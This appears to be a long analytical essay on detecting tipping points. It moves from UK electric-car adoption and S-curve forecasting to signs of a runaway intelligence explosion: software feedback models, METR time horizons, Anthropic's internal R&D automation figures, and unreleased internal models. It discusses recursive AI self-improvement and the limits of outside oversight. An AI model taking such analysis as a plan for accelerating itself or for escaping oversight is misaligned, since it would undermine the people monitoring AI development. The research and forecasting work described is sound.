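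Baumgärtner had the better argument. Interest on one day resembles interest the day before, so the test should be whether that resemblance grew. A fair comparison would use artificial series with a constant autocorrelation above zero. These series drift more than shuffled ones and produce strong trends by chance more often, so the true p-values are probably higher than the published ones.

The rise in variance may only reflect the growth in interest. Electric cars drew 0.9 per cent of enquiries on the site in 2019 and 7 per cent in 2023. If the fluctuations stayed the same size in proportion to that share, the growth alone would multiply the variance by about sixty. Autocorrelation doesn't have this problem, but it tended to jump when one of the five spikes entered the window. Boulton and colleagues accepted that the spikes violate the theory's assumption of steady random noise, but found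 that both signals still rose when they filtered the spikes out more thoroughly.

### Differences by price

Cheap electric cars were likely to match the price of similar petrol cars before expensive electric cars did, so different parts of the market might tip at different times. Boulton and colleagues divided the adverts into £5,000 price bands. In the £10,000–£15,000 and £15,000–£20,000 bands, electric cars' share of advert views seemed to tip from December 2022. Both signals had risen beforehand, and autocorrelation had come close to 1, the theoretical threshold for tipping.

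Among all the price bands, autocorrelation tended to rise in those up to about £70,000, and variance tended to rise in those below £60,000. Most of these trends were not statistically significant, especially those in autocorrelation. Boulton and colleagues also selected the cheaper bands because they seemed to have tipped, which risks the prosecutor's fallacy.

Falling prices could also produce a sudden rise in views of electric cars within a price band, without any change in what buyers want. If an electric car drops from £22,000 to £19,000, it moves into a cheaper band, and people browsing that band see more electric cars. From March 2023, many electric cars sold new in 2020 came back from three-year leases. The larger supply pushed prices down, which Boulton and colleagues think plausibly drove the upturn in views. They treat the matching of prices as support for a tipping point. Matching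 prices may have started a self-propelling switch, but a one-off increase in supply would have looked much the same at first.

### Does a growing share have an equilibrium?

Baumgärtner asked what a tipping point could mean for a technology that spreads along an S-curve for decades. Grimalda suggested that the car market might have infinitely many equilibria, from no electric cars to only electric cars, each balancing supply and demand at some price. The market could then move gradually from one to the next without crossing a threshold.

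Boulton and colleagues replied that the tipping point is a critical mass, the level of adoption at which one more buyer eventually brings in most of the rest. They pointed to feedbacks that could create a tipping point. Batteries get cheaper as factories make more of them, and charging networks grow as more drivers need them. They also cited the early 1900s, when steam, electric and petrol cars coexisted until petrol took over.

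Whether such a critical mass exists determines whether slowing down is possible at all. In plain logistic growth, a small market share *x* has no stable state to return to. If a few extra people buy the product, the gap between the new path and the old one grows. Recovery can't slow down because there is none. A simple equation with a critical mass *c* is

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*x* − *c*)(1 − *x*)

where *x* runs from 0 to 1. A share below *c* now shrinks back toward zero, and when *x* is very small it does so at the rate *c*. If falling prices lower the critical mass from 0.3 to 0.03, recovery takes ten times as long, and the usual signals should appear.

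The fall in advert views after each spike is consistent with the equation with a critical mass, but it would also occur if people lost interest in the news while sales followed a plain S-curve. Looking at an advert is free, so how browsing recovers is weak evidence about whether car ownership has a stable state. For independent evidence, Boulton and colleagues rely on Norway, where electric cars have already taken over the market along an S-curve. That doesn't settle the question either, because a market with a critical mass also follows an S-curve once the share exceeds *c*.

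### Used-car sales since the study

Boulton and colleagues wrote that a tipping point in sales might follow the one in attention. Sales of electric cars have grown quickly since then, but the market hasn't switched to them. They made up 1.7 per cent of British used-car sales in the second quarter of 2023, just before Boulton and colleagues' data ended, according to RAC's *EVs are electrifying the UK's used car market* (2023). The share was 2.4 per cent a year later, according to Morningstar's *Demand for electric vehicles sparks surge in used car sales in UK*. *Used car market returns to growth as EV sales accelerate* (2026), from the motor industry's trade association, SMMT, gives a share of 3.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and 5.5 per cent in the same quarter of 2026, when petrol and diesel cars still made up 86.7 per cent of sales.

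The spring of 2026 also brought a new shock, as conflict in the Middle East raised fuel prices. Sales of used electric cars in April were 110.9 per cent higher than a year earlier, though a tax change had made the spring of 2025 unusually weak. The year-on-year increase fell to 57.6 per cent in May and 37.8 per cent in June. *EVs lead the charge as used car market grows* (Allan, 2026) puts the increase for the third quarter at 23.2 per cent.

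Together, these reports imply an electric share of about 4.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, 5.5 per cent in the second and roughly 5 per cent in the third. The time of year probably doesn't explain the fall, because in 2025 the share rose between the second and third quarters, to the 4.0 per cent given in SMMT's *Used EV market enjoys record uptake as one in 25 buyers switch*. Between 2023 and 2025 the share grew by about 39 per cent a year. At that pace it would have risen from 4.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 5.1 per cent in the third without any shock. Expensive fuel therefore seems to have raised sales for a few months without moving the market into a new state.

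These figures don't refute the study, which set no date for a switch in sales and made its strongest claim about particular price bands. Used-car sales would also be slow to show a switch, because the supply depends on earlier sales of new cars, and only 16.5 per cent of new cars were electric in 2023. But if buyers had already switched, a shortage of used electric cars should have driven up their prices, which instead fell in 2023.

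New cars are further along. Xinhua's *Britain's new car registration logs robust growth in November* (2026) reports a record electric share of 34.3 per cent, only slightly behind petrol. Manufacturers had made a year-end push to meet a legal sales target, as they had in the two previous years. From January to November 2026 the share was 27.2 per cent, against a target of 33. SMMT, which wants the government to relax the targets, says manufacturers have spent £15 billion subsidising demand since the rules began in 2024. A switch that depends on subsidies of that size is not yet self-sustaining. Year-end pushes also make monthly sales vary more, so an analyst who didn't know about the legal deadline could mistake the rising variance for a warning signal.

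### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

An accelerating adoption curve may be about to level off, and the early data give almost no sign of it. Suppose one quantity grows exponentially and another follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, both starting at 1 with the same growth constant.

| Exponential | Logistic with ceiling 100 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.98 | 1% |
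| 5 | 4.8 | 4% |
| 10 | 9.2 | 8% |
| 20 | 16.8 | 16% |
| 50 | 33.6 | 33% |
| 100 | 50.3 | 50% |

When the exponential reaches 10, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 is still less than a tenth below it, and measurement errors of that size are common. With a ceiling of 1,000, the logistic curve would be at 9.9 at the same moment, so an observer could hardly tell whether the ceiling was 100, 1,000 or absent.

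In practice the task is harder still, because the observer doesn't know the growth constant and has to estimate it from the same data. An exponential with a slightly lower growth rate and a slightly different starting value stays within little more than 1 per cent of the logistic curve up to that point. The two separate clearly only as the logistic curve approaches its midpoint, where growth stops accelerating.

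The used-car figures show how unstable such estimates are. Three equally spaced values determine a logistic curve, and the shares of 1.7, 2.4 and 3.3 per cent for the second quarters of 2023 to 2025 give a ceiling of about 12 per cent. But 3.3 is rounded. A true value of 3.26 would give a ceiling of 9 per cent, and 3.34 would give 22 per cent. For 2026, the logistic curve predicts a share of 4.4 per cent, and an exponential through the first and last values predicts 4.6 per cent. The actual share was 5.5 per cent, so the fuel shock mattered far more than the choice of curve. Because growth had sped up, a logistic curve fitted to the last three values has no ceiling.

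Forecasters have long made errors of this kind. Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured them in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994) by fitting about 35,000 simulated curves. They found that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling is within 20 per cent of the true one nine times out of ten. This is reassuring only for forecasters who already have data for half of the curve, and it assumes that growth is logistic.

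Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, studied how estimates for twelve real innovations changed as more data arrived. The estimated ceiling on adoption was often close to the number of people who had already adopted. On average, each 10 per cent rise in adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5 per cent. If that pattern held over a tenfold increase, the estimate would more than triple. Forecasters who fit diffusion curves early therefore tend to expect growth to stop too soon.

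Electric cars' share of the new car market in Britain could have led to the same mistake. Boulton and colleagues noted that the share seemed to reach a plateau in 2023, when it was 16.5 per cent. Anyone who took that for the ceiling would have been wrong, because within three years the share was more than ten percentage points higher.

A forecast can also look right for decades before it fails. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the population of the United States. The curve had a ceiling of about 197 million and a turning point in 1914, after which each decade should have added fewer people than the last. It was still within 2 per cent of the census in 1950. For 2020 it implied about 190 million people, but the country had 331 million. The population had grown by about 14 million in the 1910s and by nearly 33 million in the 1990s, so the predicted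 turning point was at least eighty years too early.

These errors weaken a common argument against a Singularity, that rapid growth in a technology must be the early part of an S-curve. That is probably true of any single technology, but forecasters can't tell from early data whether the ceiling is slightly above the present level or a thousand times higher. Early data are equally poor evidence that growth will continue. Forecasters have to estimate the ceiling from other information, such as the number of potential buyers or a physical limit.

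### Jumps measured in years

Some technologies improve in jumps. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, measured past jumps to help estimate how likely abrupt progress in AI is. It expressed the size of each jump as the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then jumped from 100 to 200, the jump would count as 50 years. If the analyst assumed that the record had been growing by 2 per cent a year instead, the same jump would count as 35 years.

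AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump in technology substantial if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100 years. The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. They judged that ten events had produced large jumps that clearly departed from the earlier trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) describes each of these events as adding more to some measure of technology than another century of the previous trend would have.

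The score depends heavily on how fast earlier progress was, so it can be large because almost nothing had happened before. In AI Impacts' (2015) record of speeds for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic, Columbus's second voyage, at 5.8 knots, counts as a jump of 1,465 years, and the first intercontinental ballistic missile, at about 10,000 knots, counts as roughly 500. The missile added far more speed, but aircraft had already been getting faster for decades.

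AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports that the investigation began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced discontinuously. The share of its trends that contained jumps is therefore much higher than it would be for technologies in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a broader list of 50 technologies and estimates that about four would show a large and clear jump, though it allows that this may be too high. The estimate covers each technology's whole history, so the chance in any one year is far smaller.

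A trend can't give warning of these jumps, because AI Impacts defined them as departures from the trend. Critical slowing down can't be measured in a series of records either, because a record stands until somebody breaks it, so the series doesn't fluctuate around an equilibrium.

Some jumps still followed visible preparations. AI Impacts counts the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, as 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a message across the ocean. Engineers had already laid a working cable under the English Channel in 1851, and an attempt to cross the Atlantic had failed in 1857. Anyone following the project knew that a jump was possible, but not whether the next attempt would succeed. The 1858 cable stopped working within weeks, and there was no lasting connection until 1866.

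The atomic bomb is a harder case. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argues that people wrongly attribute the bomb's suddenness to physics alone, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was part of the technological progress. Another replies that people can explain away any discontinuity in history by choosing a period and measure that suit their argument. Both have a point. The bomb's explosive power was a real leap, but the factories that made the material took years to build. They would have been a warning sign to anyone who knew their purpose, but the American government kept it secret.

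A jump in one technology is weak evidence that a Singularity is coming. AI Impacts found ten clear jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and none of them set off runaway technological growth. The telegraph made messages much faster, but it did not similarly speed up ships, medicine or the invention of new telegraphs. A jump in a technology that speeds up research in general would be a stronger sign.

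### From one product to many technologies

Electric cars do the same job as petrol cars, and the rest of the economy can stay much the same when they replace them. A Singularity would change many technologies together, so an analyst would need to know whether separate transitions were becoming linked.

Suppose 100 products are each due for replacement, and each switch takes five years. If the switches start evenly over fifty years, about two products begin to change each year. Individual markets tip abruptly, but the economy as a whole changes gradually. If a common cause instead starts all the switches within two years, the whole economy changes within seven. The history of any one product could be identical in both cases.

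If markets are linked, adoption of their products could rise and fall together. Suppose adoption of each of 100 products fluctuates by 10 per cent around its trend. If the fluctuations are independent, total adoption fluctuates by only 1 per cent. If every pair of products has a correlation of 0.2, the total fluctuates by 4.6 per cent, and its variance is about twenty times as large. An analyst who studied one product at a time would miss this increase. A recession also makes people put off many purchases at once, so the analyst would have to separate shared economic shocks from real links between technologies.

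Global Tipping Points (2023) suggests measuring resilience separately in the social and technical parts of a transition, since each can affect the other. The signals might show an old technology weakening or a new one becoming more firmly established. For electric cars, this could mean comparing buyers' interest with battery costs and the spread of chargers. For a wider transition, the most useful technical measures would probably be those of inputs that many products share, such as computing power or energy, because a sudden fall in their cost could start many transitions at once.

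Adoption data would still miss an intelligence explosion that began inside one company, before customers had anything new to adopt.

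## Signs of a runaway in AI development

A Singularity in the sense of an intelligence explosion would probably begin inside a few AI companies, whose models already do part of the research that produces their successors. Some of the evidence in this section measures that feedback loop directly, whereas Nordhaus could only look for effects on the economy.

### How strong the loop has to be

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would follow if AI systems could do all of a company's AI research. Better software would let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which would improve the software again. This loop wouldn't have to wait for factories to make new chips. But the easiest improvements come first, and each further one takes more work.

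The outcome depends on a quantity called *r*, the number of times the software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do each day is proportional to the level of the software, *S*. If *I* is the total effort to date, then in suitable units

d*I*/d*t* = *S*, where *S* = *I*^*r*

Doubling *S* requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The automated workforce is also twice as productive as it was during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress keeps speeding up. In the table, the first doubling takes 100 days.

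| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 283 days | 17.5 years | Over 3,000 years |
| 0.8 | 119 days | 200 days | 476 days |
| 1.0 | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| 1.2 | 89 days | 63 days | 35 days |
| 3.6 | 61 days | 14 days | 1 day |

Eth and Davidson compared the pace of past software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that *r* is probably above 1. Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* That range includes both a loop that nearly stops and one that runs away within a year.

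Much of the uncertainty is about what counts as research effort. Suppose software becomes three times as efficient each year while the number of researchers doubles. Then *r* is log 3/log 2, or about 1.6. But researchers also need chips for their experiments. If total effort, including chips, grew fourfold, *r* would be log 3/log 4, or about 0.8, which would suggest no runaway.

A fixed supply of chips also raises the threshold. If labour and experiments contribute equally, doubling the labour alone multiplies total effort by only 1.4, and *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so automated researchers might work around the shortage.

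Some algorithms bring large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms would then come from bigger computers and would stop if computing power stopped growing. Davidson thinks the correction for this effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, during which scale changes little. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

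### Longer tasks at a steady pace

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known public measure of their progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

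Growth from roughly 1 hour to 27 hours over the 20 months to November 2026 is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time that year at about 135 days. If growth had been hyperbolic, the doubling time would have shrunk 27-fold to five days by now, but it is about 110. By the doubling-time rule, hyperbolic growth would also have reached infinity in December 2025.

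A milder acceleration is still possible. Greenblatt gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. If the doubling time keeps shrinking at the rate implied by a fall from 135 days to 110 over 4.75 doublings, all the remaining doublings would take about seven years in total. If the 2025 figure was really 120 days, they would take more than fifteen years, and if it was 110, growth would be exponential and would not reach a singularity at any finite date. Nobody knows the doubling time accurately enough to choose between these cases.

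The doubling time has not shortened over the past year. *METR Time Horizons*, written after a January 2026 update, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate as in November. The paper forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

The set of tasks has changed twice in this period, so the comparison is rough. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours. Estimates for individual models moved mainly because of the new tasks and random noise. Even so, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning from May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update introduced longer and more open-ended tasks. Estimates near the top of the old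 set were very uncertain. One model's horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, horizons take 13 months to grow from the lower figure to the upper one.

Multiplying task length by the same amount also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent acceleration before 2025 may come from measuring progress by task length. This doesn't affect the growth since March 2025, because the best models' time horizons had already passed 30 minutes by then.

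In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the same objection to every measure of AI capability. Whether progress looks exponential therefore depends on the measure, as in Sandberg's linear takeover. The problem is less serious for a measure tied to the mechanism, such as how long a company takes to produce a given improvement with a given number of chips.

### Other measures that have sped up

A model learns by predicting text, and its log-perplexity measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI has published this figure for 13 of its models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

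This is a striking change, and measuring it did not require estimating how long a person would take to do a task. But the steep part covers less than a year and only a few models, and the sample contains only code. Training on more code could make the line steeper without an equal gain in other abilities. Two straight lines also describe a single change of pace, whereas in a runaway the second line would keep getting steeper.

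Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have trained their models intensively in these fields because a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the suspected acceleration, too little to detect one reliably.

The combined revenue of AI companies can grow faster each year even if each company grows at a constant rate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company starts with ten times the revenue of another and grows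 3.5-fold a year while the smaller grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

### Measurements from inside the companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI research. In September 2026 the company began publishing its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper estimated that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

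IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's part in its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from 0, no AI involvement, to 5, full autonomy. AI "led" work rated at level 4, which means it did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Nothing reached level 5, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work.

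Anthropic's model rated its own contribution, so the exact figure may be unreliable. But if any overrating was the same in both months, the rise is real and much too large to be noise. Anthropic says it will have outside evaluators check such measurements.

The share of tasks that AI can do is a poor guide to how fast research will go. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from automating the last few tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The speed of the slowest remaining step may be a better warning sign than the average level of automation.

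Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues that Anthropic's chart should not be read as a sign of an intelligence explosion. He distinguishes six things that people confuse: delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Programmers have already gone through the early stages. Many teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people, and he thinks the benefits to users remain unclear. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI does every specified task, because they will still do the work that nobody can specify as a task.

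METR tried to measure the speed of progress directly, with unusual access to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that capabilities at the company had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the initial acceleration and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

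Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the published graph and showed that it also fitted quite well with a jump when a larger family of models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore have been a one-time gain.

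Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress could imply a much larger change in how researchers work. Capability depends on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the pace of progress. If experiments matter as much as labour, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about tenfold.

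Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain, which Cotra says matches surprisingly well. But METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised the company for relying on a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. METR also warned that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation, so a company that watches only for level 5 could miss the start of the acceleration.

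Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. In November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Few warning signs in this field have a threshold set in advance, as this one does, but Anthropic also controls the evidence on whether it has been crossed.

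Chan and colleagues want governments to require such evidence. They would place auditors inside AI companies and make the companies report how much research AI does, how fast capabilities improve, how they divide their research spending and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. Together, these measures would show whether automation was speeding up AI development, which Anthropic's 26 per cent alone can't show. Chan and colleagues consider a runaway a serious possibility, since automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands, but they call the evidence for one preliminary.

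### Naam's case that no explosion is visible

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI, but argues that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He points to OpenAI data in which AI automated only short pieces of research, to the growing resources needed for each further gain, and to the lack of any visible acceleration.

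Events since September have weakened the last of these arguments. Within two months, METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, and OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures. Smith describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is likely but accept that progress has sped up. They worry that each unit of progress now costs more. Higher spending can produce a temporary acceleration, but a loop that depends on ever higher spending will stop when the money runs out.

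Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better AI adds research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better AI. METR's report convinced him that the first stage was much stronger than he had thought, but changed his view of the second only slightly. Research had doubled in speed without running short of computing power, which rules out the most severe bottlenecks but not ones that appear later. He also raised his estimate for the third stage a little. He now expects full automation much sooner, but still considers an explosion "far from inevitable".

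The strength of the loop is the product of its three stages, so moderate disagreements about each stage multiply. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI adds 2 per cent to research labour, each extra 1 per cent of labour adds 0.5 per cent to effort, and each extra 1 per cent of effort improves AI by 1.2 per cent. The product is 1.2, enough for a runaway. With values of 1, 0.3 and 0.5, it is 0.15, which is in the range Naam's estimate implies. These invented figures show why the two sides can look at similar data and reach opposite conclusions. The second stage is the most important to measure, which a company could do by giving some teams more AI labour without more chips and comparing their progress with that of other teams.

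*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) added figures for the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from METR's tests gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. The gaps were 33-fold and 41-fold when he compared the same models. He also reports that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October.

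Naam discusses one reply, that some real tasks may be impossible. If 15 per cent of them were, a model would have to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, and its measured horizon would be very short even if it found long tasks little harder than short ones. That could explain much of the gap in level. Impossible tasks seem less likely to explain the slower growth, which is the stronger part of his case, although four months is a short period.

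In other tests, too, models do worse at work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

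The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks such weaknesses may not last. Models went from struggling to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2026, and Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because researchers can check many of its results. That is true of making a training run cheaper but less true of choosing a line of research, since it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. If this kind of judgement is the last bottleneck, AI-designed evaluations that experts find useful would be a better sign of an approaching runaway than another doubling of the time horizon.

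### Looking for slower recovery

In AI research, critical slowing down would mean that bursts of progress last longer as *g*, the average number of further advances each advance leads to, approaches 1. Naam's estimate corresponds to a *g* of 0.1 to 0.2, so there would be little slowing to detect yet.

The analyses of time horizons, log-perplexity and Anthropic's capability index described above test whether progress has changed pace, but not whether it takes longer to return to normal after a disturbance. The public series would be poorly suited to that second test because they are short and have no stable level to return to. If Fithian's 26 systems were split into two windows of 13, for example, a rise in autocorrelation from 0.6 to 0.8 from one to the next would be only 0.7 standard errors.

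AI companies have better data. They could record how many improvements their researchers make each week and see how long the rate stays high after staff get a new model or a new block of chips. If each of these bursts lasted longer than the last, after allowing for its size, *g* would probably be rising. Outsiders would need the companies' records to run this test.

### Canaries

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a different kind of warning sign in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). Miners once carried canaries because the birds collapsed before toxic gas harmed people. An AI canary is an ability that would make many others possible, so progress on it should come before a much larger change. To find canaries, experts list the milestones on the way to some outcome and draw arrows from each one to those that depend on it. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the candidate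 canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew on interviews with 25 experts to suggest three early warning signs of AI that matches people at most tasks. The first was forming abstract, symbol-like representations, which they thought would support grammar, mathematical reasoning and other abilities. The second was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, reuse it and revise it as new information arrives. The third was using concepts that can't be seen directly, such as number or the forces acting on an object.

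Models have passed the first milestone, judged by its expected results, since they write grammatically and prove major theorems. They have also passed the last, at least on written problems, since they routinely solve problems about numbers and forces. Flexible memory is harder to judge. AI agents save notes and search them later, which meets a loose definition. A strict definition would require a model to revise what it has learned as it works, and a model whose internal parameters stay fixed after training doesn't do this.

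The method is weak here because nobody can easily observe whether a model forms symbol-like representations. The best evidence is success at the abilities the canary was meant to give early warning of, and that comes too late. The method would work better for the research loop, whose steps are easier to observe. Experts could map what has to happen before AI can run a research programme alone and agree in advance on a test for each step. Vinge's symptoms had no such map, so nobody could say which should come first.

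### Models that outsiders can't test

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. METR's public list of time horizons covers only some released models. Every public series therefore lags behind the most capable systems.

The same lag matters more when progress is faster, so the public record would be most out of date once a runaway had begun. If public models are six months behind and horizons double every 3.6 months, the unreleased models' horizon is 3.2 times as long. If the doubling time fell to one month, it would be 64 times as long.

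Axios reports that staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If companies did this, public progress could level off while their internal research accelerated. Outside observers might then conclude that AI had reached a ceiling, as forecasters have often done with S-curves. Reports on unreleased models would show whether progress had actually slowed, if companies couldn't redact the main findings.

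### Interest rates and share prices

Market prices might give early warning, because investors have strong reasons to forecast correctly. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, first circulated in 2023. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or to die. If many investors expected either, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates after inflation. Long-term rates were low in 2023, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect either outcome in the coming decades.

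A simple version of the standard model shows how strong the signal should be. Suppose people discount the future by 1 per cent a year and expect 2 per cent growth, which gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent. If everyone were certain of 30 per cent growth for the next ten years, the ten-year rate would be 31 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of such a boom it would be about 9 per cent, and with a 10 per cent chance about 4 per cent.

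Very low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider an explosion likely soon, but much weaker evidence that they dismiss the possibility. A one-in-ten chance raises the rate by only one percentage point, and government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily do the same.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond markets reacted to major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas the theory predicts that they would rise if a release made an explosion seem more likely. Investors may have judged extreme outcomes less likely. They may also have expected the gains to go to a few owners of AI companies while other people saved more for fear of losing their jobs, which would lower rates even if an explosion were coming.

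Share prices are even harder to interpret. Newsroom America mentions Anthropic's "blockbuster" sale of shares to the public, but investors would also pay a high price for a company they expected to be very profitable without a runaway. A runaway might even ruin the company's shareholders if governments took control of the technology or competition drove its price toward zero. Interest rates are a better signal because they respond to expectations for the whole economy, but only once many investors share those expectations.

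### Whether anyone would act on a warning

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no sign of approaching AGI would produce agreement that it was time to act. He cited a 1960s experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when two actors in the room ignored it. On this view, a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected experts to keep disagreeing about AGI until very late.

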